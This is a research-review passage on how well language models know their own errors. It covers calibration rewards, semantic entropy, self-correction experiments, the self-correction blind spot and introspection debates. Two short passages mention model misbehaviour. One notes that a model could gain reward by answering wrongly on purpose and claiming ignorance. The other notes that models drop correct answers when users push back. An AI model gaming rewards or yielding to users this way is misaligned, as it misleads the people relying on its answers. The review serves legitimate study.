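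Barkan and colleagues found that the models chose roughly rationally, given the probabilities they stated. They take this as evidence that models report their confidence reliably. Kumaran's results suggest the narrower conclusion that the stated probabilities may accurately reflect whatever guides the model's choices but still predict its success poorly.

The researchers also had ten models update their forecasts while working on 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. Only four, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at separating success from failure after finishing than at the first step, even though tests and error messages provide evidence the model did not write. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Reasoning did not help. The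 newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are from late 2025, so more recent ones may do better.

These forecasts can also be right without any self-knowledge. A model that has learned which programming tasks are generally hard could predict many of its failures from that alone.

### Training a model to report its confidence

Reinforcement learning often rewards a reasoning model with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model's stated confidence makes no difference to this reward. In 2025, Mehul Damani and colleagues added a penalty for inaccurate confidence. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

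$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

If an answer has a 20% chance of being right, the expected reward is −0.45 when the model states 90% confidence and 0.04 when it states 20%. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, where it is $p^2$. Since $p^2$ increases with $p$, the reward doesn't favor giving a worse answer just to make its confidence easier to state. Damani and colleagues found that this reward improved calibration without lowering accuracy, including on kinds of question absent from training, whereas the usual reward made calibration worse.

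*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* rewards a model for accurate yes-or-no reports of whether it knows the answer to a trivia question. The model answers the question in one prompt and gives the report in another, so it cannot base the report on its written answer. It gets one point for a right answer and one point if its report matches the outcome. Without the point for right answers, the model could get full reward by answering wrongly on purpose and always saying that it didn't know. The training makes many copies of the model, adds random noise to the weights of each, and moves the model's weights towards those of the copies that scored highest.

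Training raised the $d'$ of five small open models from between 0.04 and 0.64 to between 0.89 and 1.02. Without this training, GPT-5.2 scored 0.94, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68. The larger models answered many more questions correctly, but their reports were not much more informative. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it did not know an answer, it answered correctly in the other prompt 82% of the time.

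The training used English trivia, but the gains carried over to other datasets and languages. In one check, the researchers taught a model some fictional facts and then trained its self-reports on ordinary trivia only. The model also became better at reporting which fictional facts it knew, which it could not have done merely by memorising which trivia questions it tended to get right. However, the training changed some models' answers as well as their self-reports. The accuracy of one 3-billion-parameter model rose from 36% to 51%.

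A third approach uses the probe by Xi and colleagues to label training data. The researchers sampled 20 responses to each training question and scored each one with the probe. They replaced the model's stated confidence with the probe's score, and had another model select examples in which the wording still fitted the new number. They then fine-tuned the base version of the same model on the selected examples. The fine-tuned model states its confidence in words and no longer needs the probe.

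For Qwen, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA and from 0.542 to 0.113 on average across the other three benchmarks. A variant that gave each response the average score for its question reached 0.099. This fits the finding that the probe distinguishes between questions better than between answers to the same question. The probe averaged about 0.056 on those three benchmarks, so the model learned to report much, but not all, of the probe's signal.

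The researchers also trained the model on the share of each question's sampled answers that were right. This share predicted how often the model would be right more accurately than the probe's scores did, but training on it produced a less well calibrated model. They explain that the probe's scores depend only on information in the hidden states, which the model can learn to report. The share of right answers also varies for reasons the hidden states do not encode, and the model can only memorise that variation. If so, the original Qwen had information about its likely errors that it did not report.

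A better-calibrated confidence score can still fail to reveal an error. In one training example, Qwen had named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85, but the right answer is Glasgow. The probe lowered the score to 66, which is an improvement but still implies that York is probably correct. Xi and colleagues also limit their claims to factual questions, and they cite work by Jang and colleagues in which calibration training did not transfer between families of tasks.

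All three methods depend on an answer key. Damani and colleagues' method and the training on yes-or-no reports both use it to compute the reward. Xi and colleagues use it to train the probe, and it affects the model through the probe's scores. If the key contained the same false birthdays as the training text, each method would teach the model to be confident in them.

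## Checking an answer by sampling, rereading and revising

A model can check an answer without an answer key by answering the same question again and comparing the results. DeepSeek gave three different answers about one birthday, so at least two were wrong. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of disagreement with a method that also works when the model phrases the same answer in different ways.

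### Comparing several answers

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the calculation in three steps:

1. Draw several answers to the question, typically ten, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. "He was born on 3 July" and "His birthday is July 3rd" form one group. "He was born in July" goes in another, because it follows from the first two but they do not follow from it.
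3. Compute the entropy of the groups,

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the answers in group $k$.

If a model gives one date nine times and another date once, then

$$H = -0.9 \ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln 0.1 \approx 0.33.$$

If its ten answers split 4–3–3 among three dates, then

$$H = -0.4 \ln 0.4 - 2 \times 0.3 \ln 0.3 \approx 1.09.$$

Ten matching answers would give zero, and ten different answers would give about 2.30. A detector with a cutoff of 0.7 would flag the 4–3–3 split but not the 9–1 split.

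Since a person has only one birthday, at least six of the answers in the 4–3–3 split must be wrong, and at least one in the 9–1 split. But the nine matching answers could be wrong too. Treating 90% agreement as a 90% chance of being right assumes that the model is calibrated, as does the theorem that equates networks' disagreement with their error rate.

Farquhar and colleagues claim only to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. A model that learned a false date from its training text may give that date every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and the AUROC was only 0.58. Probes on the hidden states scored 0.77 to 0.92.

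### Errors that recur in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these repeated errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's answer under greedy decoding and sampled 15 more answers at random. If the first answer was wrong and all 16 meant the same thing, they called it a self-consistent error. The model may still give other answers sometimes. If it gives a certain wrong answer 95% of the time, it has a 46% chance of giving that answer in all 15 random samples.

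The researchers counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Sampling would therefore miss a larger share of the larger models' errors.

They then tested four kinds of detector on four models. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the models and the two sets of questions. For the rereading row, the model saw its own answer and gave a probability that it was true. The researchers trained each probe on one set of questions and tested it on the other.

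| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token log-probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Rereading | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

Semantic entropy fails here almost by definition. The researchers selected these errors because the samples agreed, so their entropy is close to zero. Some right answers have more varied samples and therefore higher entropy, which can push the AUROC below 0.5.

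*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that log-probabilities could in principle catch a consistent error if the model gave its own words a low probability. In Tan and colleagues' tests, they were at best only slightly better than chance. Rereading did better than log-probabilities in six of the eight comparisons, but its AUROC was still 0.09 to 0.15 lower for self-consistent errors than for inconsistent ones. That gap would be expected if models had learned some of these falsehoods in training. But inconsistent errors may also be easier to detect because a model that wavers between answers may be facing a question that it can recognise as hard. Tan and colleagues leave the causes open.

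A second model helped because it usually made different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The researchers had a second model read the first model's answer, trained a probe on the second model's hidden states, and combined its scores with those of the first model's probe. This raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors to between 0.79 and 0.88.

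However, the improvement depends on information from outside the model being checked. When Qwen2.5-72B checked answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best combination gave no weight to the smaller model's hidden states. This shows that another system can detect these errors, but not that the smaller model could have detected them alone.

### Revising without feedback

A model can also reread one answer and try to improve it, instead of comparing several. The revised answer may be better for three reasons. The model may have received new information from a tool, such as a search result or an error message from a program. It may have done more computation on the question. Or it may have evaluated the same knowledge differently, for example by recognising that an answer is wrong after failing to recall the right one. Only the last two are relevant to what a system can find out from its own representations.

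In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested revision without outside feedback, which they called intrinsic self-correction. They asked a model to answer a question, review its answer, and then answer again using the review. After two rounds, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 75.9% to 74.7%. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, it fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. GPT-4 also did worse on both tests.

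Earlier studies reported large improvements, but they used the answer key to stop the revisions once the model was right. With this help, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Each question has five options, so trying two of the remaining options at random after each wrong answer would have raised its accuracy to about 88%. Almost all of the improvement could have come from the answer key.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether a reported benefit of debate between copies of a model was due to additional computation. Three copies of GPT-3.5 answered GSM8K problems and then criticised one another's answers for two rounds, producing nine responses per problem. Debate reached 83.0% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for a single answer and 88.2% for a majority vote among nine independent answers. With the same number of responses, voting therefore improved accuracy more than debate did.

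The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) concluded that self-correction worked on tasks with reliable external feedback and that fine-tuning on large amounts of data could also make it possible.

### When revision only repairs the format

Scoring errors can also distort experiments on revision. A benchmark program has to extract the final answer from the model's text. If the model reaches its token limit before stating an answer, or states it in a form the program can't read, the program marks the response wrong. A revision that ends with a readable answer then looks like a correction, even if the model had already reached the same answer.

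Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separate this effect by splitting the change in accuracy into three parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{content}} + \Delta_{\text{recovered}} + \Delta_{\text{lost}}.$$

The content part counts only questions with a readable answer both before and after the revision. Of the other two parts, one adds right answers that became readable and the other subtracts right answers that stopped being readable.

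Revision raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on 400 multiple-choice MMLU questions by 14.5 percentage points, or 58 questions. Of these, 55 had an unreadable first answer. Changes from one readable answer to another produced a net gain of three questions.

Some of the 55 could still be real corrections, because an unreadable answer may also have been wrong. To check, the researchers kept the text the model had written before and after revision and forced it to add a single option letter to each version. This made every answer readable, and the improvement shrank to 21 questions. Across eight combinations of model and test where unreadable answers were common, this procedure closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the content part. The rest could be real corrections, or the forced letter could have given the model another chance to answer.

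Formatting can also make revision look harmful. When prompts often led Qwen3.5-2B to run out of tokens, revision lowered its accuracy on GSM8K by 21 points, and more than half of this drop came from unreadable answers. With better prompts and a higher token limit, the drop was under two points. Some of the losses Huang and colleagues reported might have had a similar cause, but nobody can repeat their GPT-3.5 experiments because OpenAI has retired the version they used.

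After separating out the effects of format, Chen and colleagues found that models with 4 billion to 12 billion parameters rarely changed a readable answer on most of the tests, so most of their errors remained. One exception was TriviaQA, where the 4-billion-parameter model made a net gain of 3 points from real changes. The 0.8- and 2-billion-parameter models changed their answers more often, usually for the worse. For two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the part of the gain due to changed content was exactly zero in all five tests, although their total gains reached 27.5 points. The evidence from these two is weaker because more than a fifth of their first answers were unreadable. The researchers ran the Qwen and Gemma models with their reasoning modes off, so those results do not show what models can do when they reason at length.

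### A calculation that comes too late for the check

A model can fail to notice an error even when it can compute the right answer. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) asked four small models whether short solutions to addition problems were valid. A typical wrong solution stated that 5 + 8 = 16 and concluded that Jane had 16 apples. All four models could complete the additions correctly every time, but they often accepted wrong solutions whose final answer repeated the false sum. When these solutions were each paired with a correct one, Qwen2.5-1.5B judged only 12% of the pairs correctly. It judged about 60% correctly when the stated sum and final answer in the wrong solution differed.

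The researchers traced the model's verdicts to what they call consistency heads. An attention head carries information from one token position to another, and these heads responded to whether the digits in the sum matched those in the conclusion. When a solution repeated the false number, the researchers replaced the activations of six such heads with activations from a solution whose numbers differed. The model then became much better at rejecting the solution. Its usual check could miss the error because repeating 16 in the conclusion was no evidence that the 16 in the sum was right.

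The model computed the correct sum too late to use it in the consistency check, which took place in the middle layers. Probes could read the sum only in the later layers. The researchers added the hidden state at layer 22, which contained the sum, to the hidden state at layer 1 at the next digit. This raised the model's accuracy on repeated errors by about 81 percentage points, with little loss on solutions whose numbers differed.

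Here the model has the information to detect an error but does not use it. Written reasoning could help, because if the model first wrote "5 + 8 = 13", its early and middle layers could compare the 13 in the text with the 16. Bertolazzi and colleagues studied only single-digit additions and models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, so larger models may check sums differently.

### The same error from the model or from a user

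People often find it easier to see other people's mistakes than their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether this is true of language models by placing an identical wrong solution either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The model then continued. If $A_{\text{user}}$ and $A_{\text{model}}$ are the shares of problems on which it went on to reach the right answer, the blind spot is

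$$1 - \frac{A_{\text{model}}}{A_{\text{user}}}.$$

For example, a model that recovers from 60% of the errors in users' messages but only 21% of those in its own replies has a blind spot of 65%, because the second rate is 65% lower than the first. Across 14 open models that do not reason at length, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The errors ranged from a wrong answer to a trivial question to mistakes in long mathematical solutions.

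The models had not written the errors in either condition, so the difference depends on where the text appears in the conversation. Tsui therefore attributes the difference to conversational role rather than authorship. Every problem contained an error, so the test measures how often a model corrects errors, but not how often it objects to correct text. A model that was more critical of users would correct many of the errors in their messages without being any better at distinguishing correct text from incorrect text.

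The effect was much smaller for mistakes that models had really made. When Tsui took errors that models had left uncorrected and presented them as a user's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The models had the knowledge to catch these errors but had missed them in their own replies. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or presenting the errors as a user's may not have been enough to make them use what they knew.

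Steering gave causal evidence for the effect of role. Tsui averaged the difference between the hidden states in the two conditions at the last token of the error. Subtracting this average while a model processed an error in its own reply made the model correct more errors, including on problems that Tsui had not used to compute it. With strong steering, Llama 3.1 8B sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new reply before correcting the error, as if a user had written the earlier text.

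*Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes avoiding the blind spot by having a model review its work in a new session, where the text looks like outside input. The paper does not measure the blind spot directly. A new session is not enough by itself, since Gemma endorsed most of its wrong trivia answers even in a fresh prompt.

### Models trained to reason at length

Models trained to reason in writing had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests, and some recovered slightly more often from errors in their own replies than from errors elsewhere. Tsui attributes this mainly to their training data. In several common instruction-tuning datasets, most examples contain no correction words such as "Wait" or "However". In OpenThoughts3, a dataset of model-written reasoning, the median example contains 170 of them. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on only 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections reduced its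 blind spot by 76%.

Adding "Wait" after the error had a similar effect without any training. When its reply contained an error, Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off reached the right answer on 12% of the problems. Adding "Wait" raised this to 87%, compared with 84% in reasoning mode. The model could therefore correct most of these errors but did not start doing so on its own. The experiment does not show whether the improvement came from additional computation or a different evaluation, because the word leads the model both to write more and to reconsider what it has written. The word could also lead a model to abandon right answers, but the experiment could not detect this because every reply contained an error.

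These results contradict any general claim that language models cannot correct their reasoning without feedback. But training with labelled feedback has often shaped this ability, since developers commonly reward reasoning models for correct final answers.

More reasoning is also likely to help a model more with a sum than with someone's birthday, because it can recalculate the sum from the numbers in the question but can't work out the date from the question alone. Qwen3-14B reasoned in writing before answering SimpleQA's factual questions, yet it got most of them wrong. With access to a source, it could have corrected many more answers, but the corrections would have come from that source.

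## Whether a model knows itself better than an observer does

Tan and colleagues caught more of Qwen's repeated errors when a second model also read its answers, so an observer can notice errors that the model misses. It is less clear whether a model knows anything about itself that an observer would miss. Researchers have reported conflicting results, partly because they define introspection differently.

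### Three standards for introspection

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, give an undemanding definition of introspection, under which a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause it. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Its response described reading the poem aloud several times, which the model cannot do, so the description was probably an imitation of how human writers talk about their work.

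Comșa and Shanahan also asked Gemini 1.0 Pro whether its sampling temperature was low or high. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. The model cannot read the setting, but a high temperature makes its text odder, and it can use that text as evidence. When it answered correctly, the setting had influenced the answer through the text. They count this as a minimal case of introspection.

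Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes up. She can report her fever correctly, and the fever caused the reading, but she has not introspected. They therefore require a form of privileged access: the model must use a process that is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, adds that the outsider should have the same training resources and see the model's inputs and outputs.

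Song and colleagues repeated the temperature experiment with two GPT and two Gemini models. Each model wrote a factual, crazy or ordinary sentence and then judged whether its own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same prompt and sentence, and no model did better than chance in either case.

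A third standard concerns the process behind the report. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes privileged access, in philosophy, as a way of knowing one's own mental states that differs from how others know them. For example, people can tell that they are hungry without observing their own behaviour. Combined with Fleming and Daw's idea of second-order confidence, this standard would require a second process that evaluates the model's own state and is distinct from both the process that produced the answer and any method an observer could use.

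Suppose a model answers "3 July", says it is 30% sure, and is in fact right about 30% of the time on such questions. Its report of confidence can meet some of the three standards and fail others, depending on where the 30% figure came from.

| Source of the 30% | Caused by the model's uncertainty? | Better than an observer? | Distinct second-order process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general belief that birthdays are hard to recall | No | No | No |
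| Ten sampled answers, three of which are "3 July" | Yes | No | No |
| The probability that selected "3 July" | Yes | Yes | No |
| A separate internal evaluation of the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An observer could draw the same ten samples with the same amount of computation, so sampling gives the model no advantage. The model would have an advantage if it could use its own probability for "3 July" in a single pass, because an observer who sees only text would need many samples to estimate that probability. But this would still be first-order confidence, with no second process involved.

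These conclusions would change if the observer could read the model's hidden states. Xi and colleagues' probe was much better calibrated than Qwen's stated confidence, though the probe was trained on labelled answers.

### How well people explain their own behaviour

Psychologists had already compared people's accounts of themselves with those of outsiders. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their own behaviour. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected their choice.

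Nisbett and Nancy Bellows used observers to find out where such explanations come from. Students read a file about a woman applying for a job, and rated how likeable, intelligent, flexible and sympathetic she was. The researchers varied the file so that only some students read, for example, that she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during her interview. The students then estimated how much each fact had influenced their ratings, and the researchers measured its real influence by comparing the ratings of students who had read it with those of students who hadn't.

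Other people, who had not seen the file, estimated how much such facts would influence someone's ratings. Their estimates closely matched the students' own. Both groups were right about which facts affected ratings of intelligence and mostly wrong about the other ratings. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the students, like the observers, had relied on common beliefs about what influences people. They accepted that people have private knowledge of other things, such as their sensations and what they are paying attention to.

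An accurate self-report is not enough to show introspection, because an observer might have given the same report. But introspection isn't ruled out when an observer is as accurate as the self-report. If a person and an observer are each right in 70% of cases, but not the same cases, the person may have information that the observer lacks.

### Predicting one's own output

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of this comparison with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models. They fine-tuned a model to predict features of its own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of what it would write. They then fine-tuned a different model, the observer, on the same facts about the first model's behaviour, and tested both on new prompts. In one pairing, the first model predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for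 the observer. In another, the figures were 49.4% and 36.6%.

After the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further fine-tuning, the model still predicted its new behaviour well, so it had not merely memorised facts about how it used to behave. But models had no advantage in predicting whether a user's hints would sway their answers, and their predictions about long replies often failed. Binder and colleagues suggest that the models internally simulate the beginning of a reply and read off the feature in question, which would work only for short replies.

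However, a model might predict itself better than an observer does simply because the observer is different from it. Someone who predicts other people by imagining what she would do will be most accurate about people like her, especially an identical twin. To show privileged access, a model has to predict itself better than it predicts a near-copy of itself.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used near-copies to control for this. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Each test item was a pair of sentences that differed in one grammatical feature, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". The researchers measured a model's preference directly from the probabilities it gave the sentences:

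$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2).$$

They also asked each model, in eight different wordings, which of two sentences was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. If a model can introspect on its preferences, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match a near-copy's probabilities. The researchers analysed 294 sentence pairs, leaving out those on which nearly all the models agreed. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and it was no higher than the similarity between models would predict.

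The result was the same when the models had to choose between two possible next words. It held for Wikipedia text, recent news, and nonsense with no right answer.

This is good evidence that a model's answers to grammar questions do not directly report its probabilities. It is weaker evidence that models cannot report those probabilities, because the prompts asked about English, not about the model. Similarly, a person may answer a grammar question from a rule she learned at school rather than from how she talks.

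In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that models not trained to predict themselves still did better, on average, at tasks about their own behaviour than other models did at tasks about the same behaviour ($p = 0.021$). A model had to predict a particular word of its reply, predict the choice it would make in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length, identify which of five similar questions had produced one of its replies, and guess a secret word from its own clues. But the other models were not near-copies of the model they were tested on, so they may have done worse because they resembled it less than it resembled itself.

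### Predicting one's own correctness

A model's advantage in predicting its own output might not help it find its errors. If DeepSeek were asked for a man's birthday and could predict perfectly that it would answer "3 July", it would still not know whether the date was right. An observer who knew the man's birthday would be much better at predicting the error, even with no special knowledge of DeepSeek.

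Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether they would answer MMLU questions correctly, and whether the other model would. When the predictor could see the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers. Qwen also has a higher average MMLU score (83.5%, compared with Llama's 78.3%), so it can recognise more wrong answers from either model.

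To reduce this advantage, the researchers hid the answers and asked the predictors only whether the model would get each question right. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy. Results were similar for other models and without fine-tuning, and the researchers concluded that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

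But if Llama answers about 78% of the questions correctly, a predictor that always output "correct" would do just as well. Both models could have scored this well without learning to tell which questions Llama would miss, so comparing their AUROCs would be more informative.

Xiao and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on records of which questions eight different models had answered correctly. The trained model's AUROC for predicting correct answers on MMLU was 0.265 higher than that of Llama 3 70B's own confidence. An observer with a record of past performance can therefore be much better at predicting errors than a larger model that has only its own confidence. The comparison does not test privileged access, because Llama had no comparable records to learn from.

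### Choices in place of reports

A language model can imitate human self-descriptions without using any information about its own states. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) therefore examines models' choices instead of their reports, much as psychologists study whether animals skip trials when they are uncertain.

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model first saw how a simulated teammate had done on earlier questions. For each new question, it then chose whether to answer or let the teammate answer, aiming for as many correct answers as possible between them. Ackerman had already tested the model alone on the same questions. If the model could detect what it knew, it should have kept the questions it had answered correctly and delegated the others.

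It could also have done this by delegating questions that looked hard. Ackerman therefore calculated the partial correlation between a model's earlier correctness and its choice, meaning the correlation that remains after removing the effects of other variables. These variables included the question's subject, length and type and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the partial correlation was at most 0.3, so earlier correctness explained at most about 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation in choices that the other variables left unexplained.

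A model might sense its uncertainty accurately even if that uncertainty is a poor guide to its errors. So where token probabilities were available, Ackerman also measured how evenly the model had spread its probability over the options in the earlier test. The partial correlation between this measure and the model's choices reached nearly 0.5, which means the measure explained about 25% of the remaining variation in those choices.

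Cues about difficulty often predicted the choices at least as well as these measures did. Some of the cues were misleading. For example, several models delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's score above what the better partner would have achieved alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Newer models generally did better, and the newest in the study date from August 2025, so current models may have improved further.

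In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. To avoid repeating itself, the model had to work out what it would have said. The best models changed their answers about half as often as they should have. On both sets of questions he analysed in detail, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers in a way that simpler strategies, such as choosing an implausible option, could not explain.

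Success in one game was not closely correlated with success in the other, which again suggests that predicting an answer and judging whether it is right are different abilities. No other model played either game as an observer, so the partial correlations rule out only the cues that Ackerman measured, and a good observer might have used others.

### Why the results differ

The positive results of Binder and Naphade mostly concern what a model will output, which the model's own computation determines. Whether the output is correct also depends on the world. A model can therefore be better than an observer at predicting its own outputs but worse at judging whether they are correct, especially if the observer knows more about the subject.

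Training affects both the model and the observer. Binder trained models to predict themselves, whereas Song, Mahowald and Hu did not. But more training can also help an observer catch up. Li expects models to have an advantage because they can reuse the mechanisms that produce their behaviour, while an observer has to learn an approximation of them. She reports that this advantage was largest with few training examples. Xiao and colleagues trained their predictors on nearly 10,000 examples each, which may have been enough to remove it.

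Differences in question difficulty can also hide self-knowledge or look like it. Suppose a model gets 90% of 50 easy questions right and 30% of 50 hard ones. An observer who knows only which questions are hard can predict the model's errors with an AUROC of 0.81. If the model predicts its own errors with the same AUROC, it may be using the same cue. To show self-knowledge beyond that, it would have to predict which of the hard questions it will get right.

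These explanations are plausible, but no experiment has varied all these factors together. In October 2026, *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* still described privileged access in language models as debated. Some researchers see better evidence for privileged access in experiments that alter a model's hidden states and ask whether it notices, since an observer who sees only the text would have little evidence of the change.

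A model's estimate of its own accuracy can be useful even without privileged access, just as a thermometer reading is useful to a patient even though anyone else could read it. When Xiao and colleagues used their small predictor to decide which of a model's answers to accept, it allowed 30% more coverage than Llama 3 70B's own confidence while keeping errors to 5%. A model working with no observer to help it would also benefit from judging its answers as well as a good observer could.

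Privileged access does not guarantee a useful estimate. A model could report its probability for "3 July" more accurately than any outsider, and that probability could still be high because the training text contained the wrong date.

### Whether a model has a self to know

In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that a language model's accurate reports of its internal states would not be introspection even if they met the causal standard. In her view, introspection gives a subject knowledge of its own mental states, and language models lack a lasting subject. Each turn of a conversation is processed separately, possibly in a different data centre, and the model continues the conversation by rereading the transcript.

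Derek Parfit held that a person can persist without a permanent self if the right kind of causal connections link her memories, beliefs and intentions over time. Zakharova denies that a transcript provides such connections. She compares a model's talk about itself to a fictional character's diary, which can be rich and convincing even though the character has no mental states to introspect.

While a model writes a reply, each new token depends on hidden states at earlier positions as well as on the transcript. The patching experiments on Gemma showed that one such state can carry an evaluation of an answer forward to a later verdict. This is an internal causal connection between a state and a report about it, though it is far less than Parfit's continuity.

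Zakharova also considers the reply that a subject lasting for a single pass could introspect, then raises an objection that does not depend on persistence. The reply seems right, because a report about a present state does not obviously need a subject that lasts longer than the report takes. In Kant's example of the elastic balls, the last substance could be aware of its present state even though it had only just received that state.

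Her other objection concerns immunity to error through misidentification. Someone who sees a stained shirt in a mirror and thinks "my shirt is stained" may be looking at another person. Sydney Shoemaker held that this kind of mistake is impossible with feelings such as hunger. A person may misdescribe what she feels, but she cannot sensibly wonder, "Someone is hungry all right, but is it me?"

Zakharova points out that models' reports about temperature fail this test. Gemini judged the style of a text, and it would have made the same judgment if another system had written it. Zakharova suggested checking whether models judge their own text better than other models' text. Song and colleagues made a comparison of this kind and found no advantage, which supports her reading.

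In Tsui's experiments, models corrected fewer of the errors inserted into their own replies than of those inserted into users' messages, although they had written none of them. Their treatment of an answer depended on where it appeared in the conversation, so a researcher could get a model to treat someone else's mistake as its own by inserting it into the model's reply.

The objection does not cover every possible report, however. When a report depends on hidden states from the same pass, there are normally no other system's states to confuse with the model's own. A researcher could copy in a state from a different run, but philosophers disagree about what similar cases in people show. As Zakharova explains Gareth Evans's view, apparent memories that come from someone else's past are only quasi-memories, because the information comes from the wrong source. By the same reasoning, a copied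 state would not show that a model's ordinary reports can misidentify their subject. Shoemaker concluded instead that if such cases are possible, memory judgments must have involved identification all along.

Immunity is also less useful for finding errors than it may appear. A fuel gauge connected to one car's tank cannot show another car's fuel level by mistake, but nobody would say that it introspects. Zakharova makes the related point, against the causal definition, that many systems monitor themselves without introspecting. A model can also find a mistake without knowing that the answer was its own. It needs to know that only to draw further conclusions, such as that it should trust itself less on similar questions.

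### Being answerable for a judgment

In *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, Rousse (2026) argues that comparing a model with an observer misses an important part of self-knowledge. Drawing on Kant and the philosopher Richard Moran, he says that people usually find out what they believe by considering the world. A woman who is asked whether she believes a food truck is closed looks at the truck rather than examining her own mind. If she concludes that it is closed, she forms the belief and learns that she has it at the same time. An observer might have predicted her belief but could not have formed it for her.

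By making the judgment, she also becomes answerable for it, so she should be able to defend it and should withdraw it if the truck's window opens. On this account, detecting an error in one's own belief differs from detecting a fault in a machine, because someone who finds that her belief is false thereby gives it up. The error she reports is therefore always in a judgment she no longer holds.

For an AI system to be answerable in this way, Rousse thinks it would need to:

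- keep its claims as commitments that persist across conversations;
- register conflicts between those commitments and new evidence;
- have a motivation of its own to get things right;
- revise a claim because evidence has shown that it was wrong.

Rousse argues that current language models lack these abilities. They often abandon a correct answer as soon as a user challenges it, and developers encourage this by rewarding agreement. He considers the objection that models can already learn from corrections during a conversation. He replies that they don't carry those corrections into the next conversation, and that a model that writes "I was mistaken" has produced a suitable response without withdrawing a commitment.

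Some experiments suggest that models behave in some respects as if their answers were commitments, and as if finding an error were a reason to withdraw one. In 2025, Dharshan Kumaran, Stephen Fleming and colleagues found that models were more likely to keep their first answer if they could see it, though they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it. In Kumaran's later experiments, models tended to keep answers they had rated highly, and Gemma changed nearly all the wrong answers that it had judged wrong.

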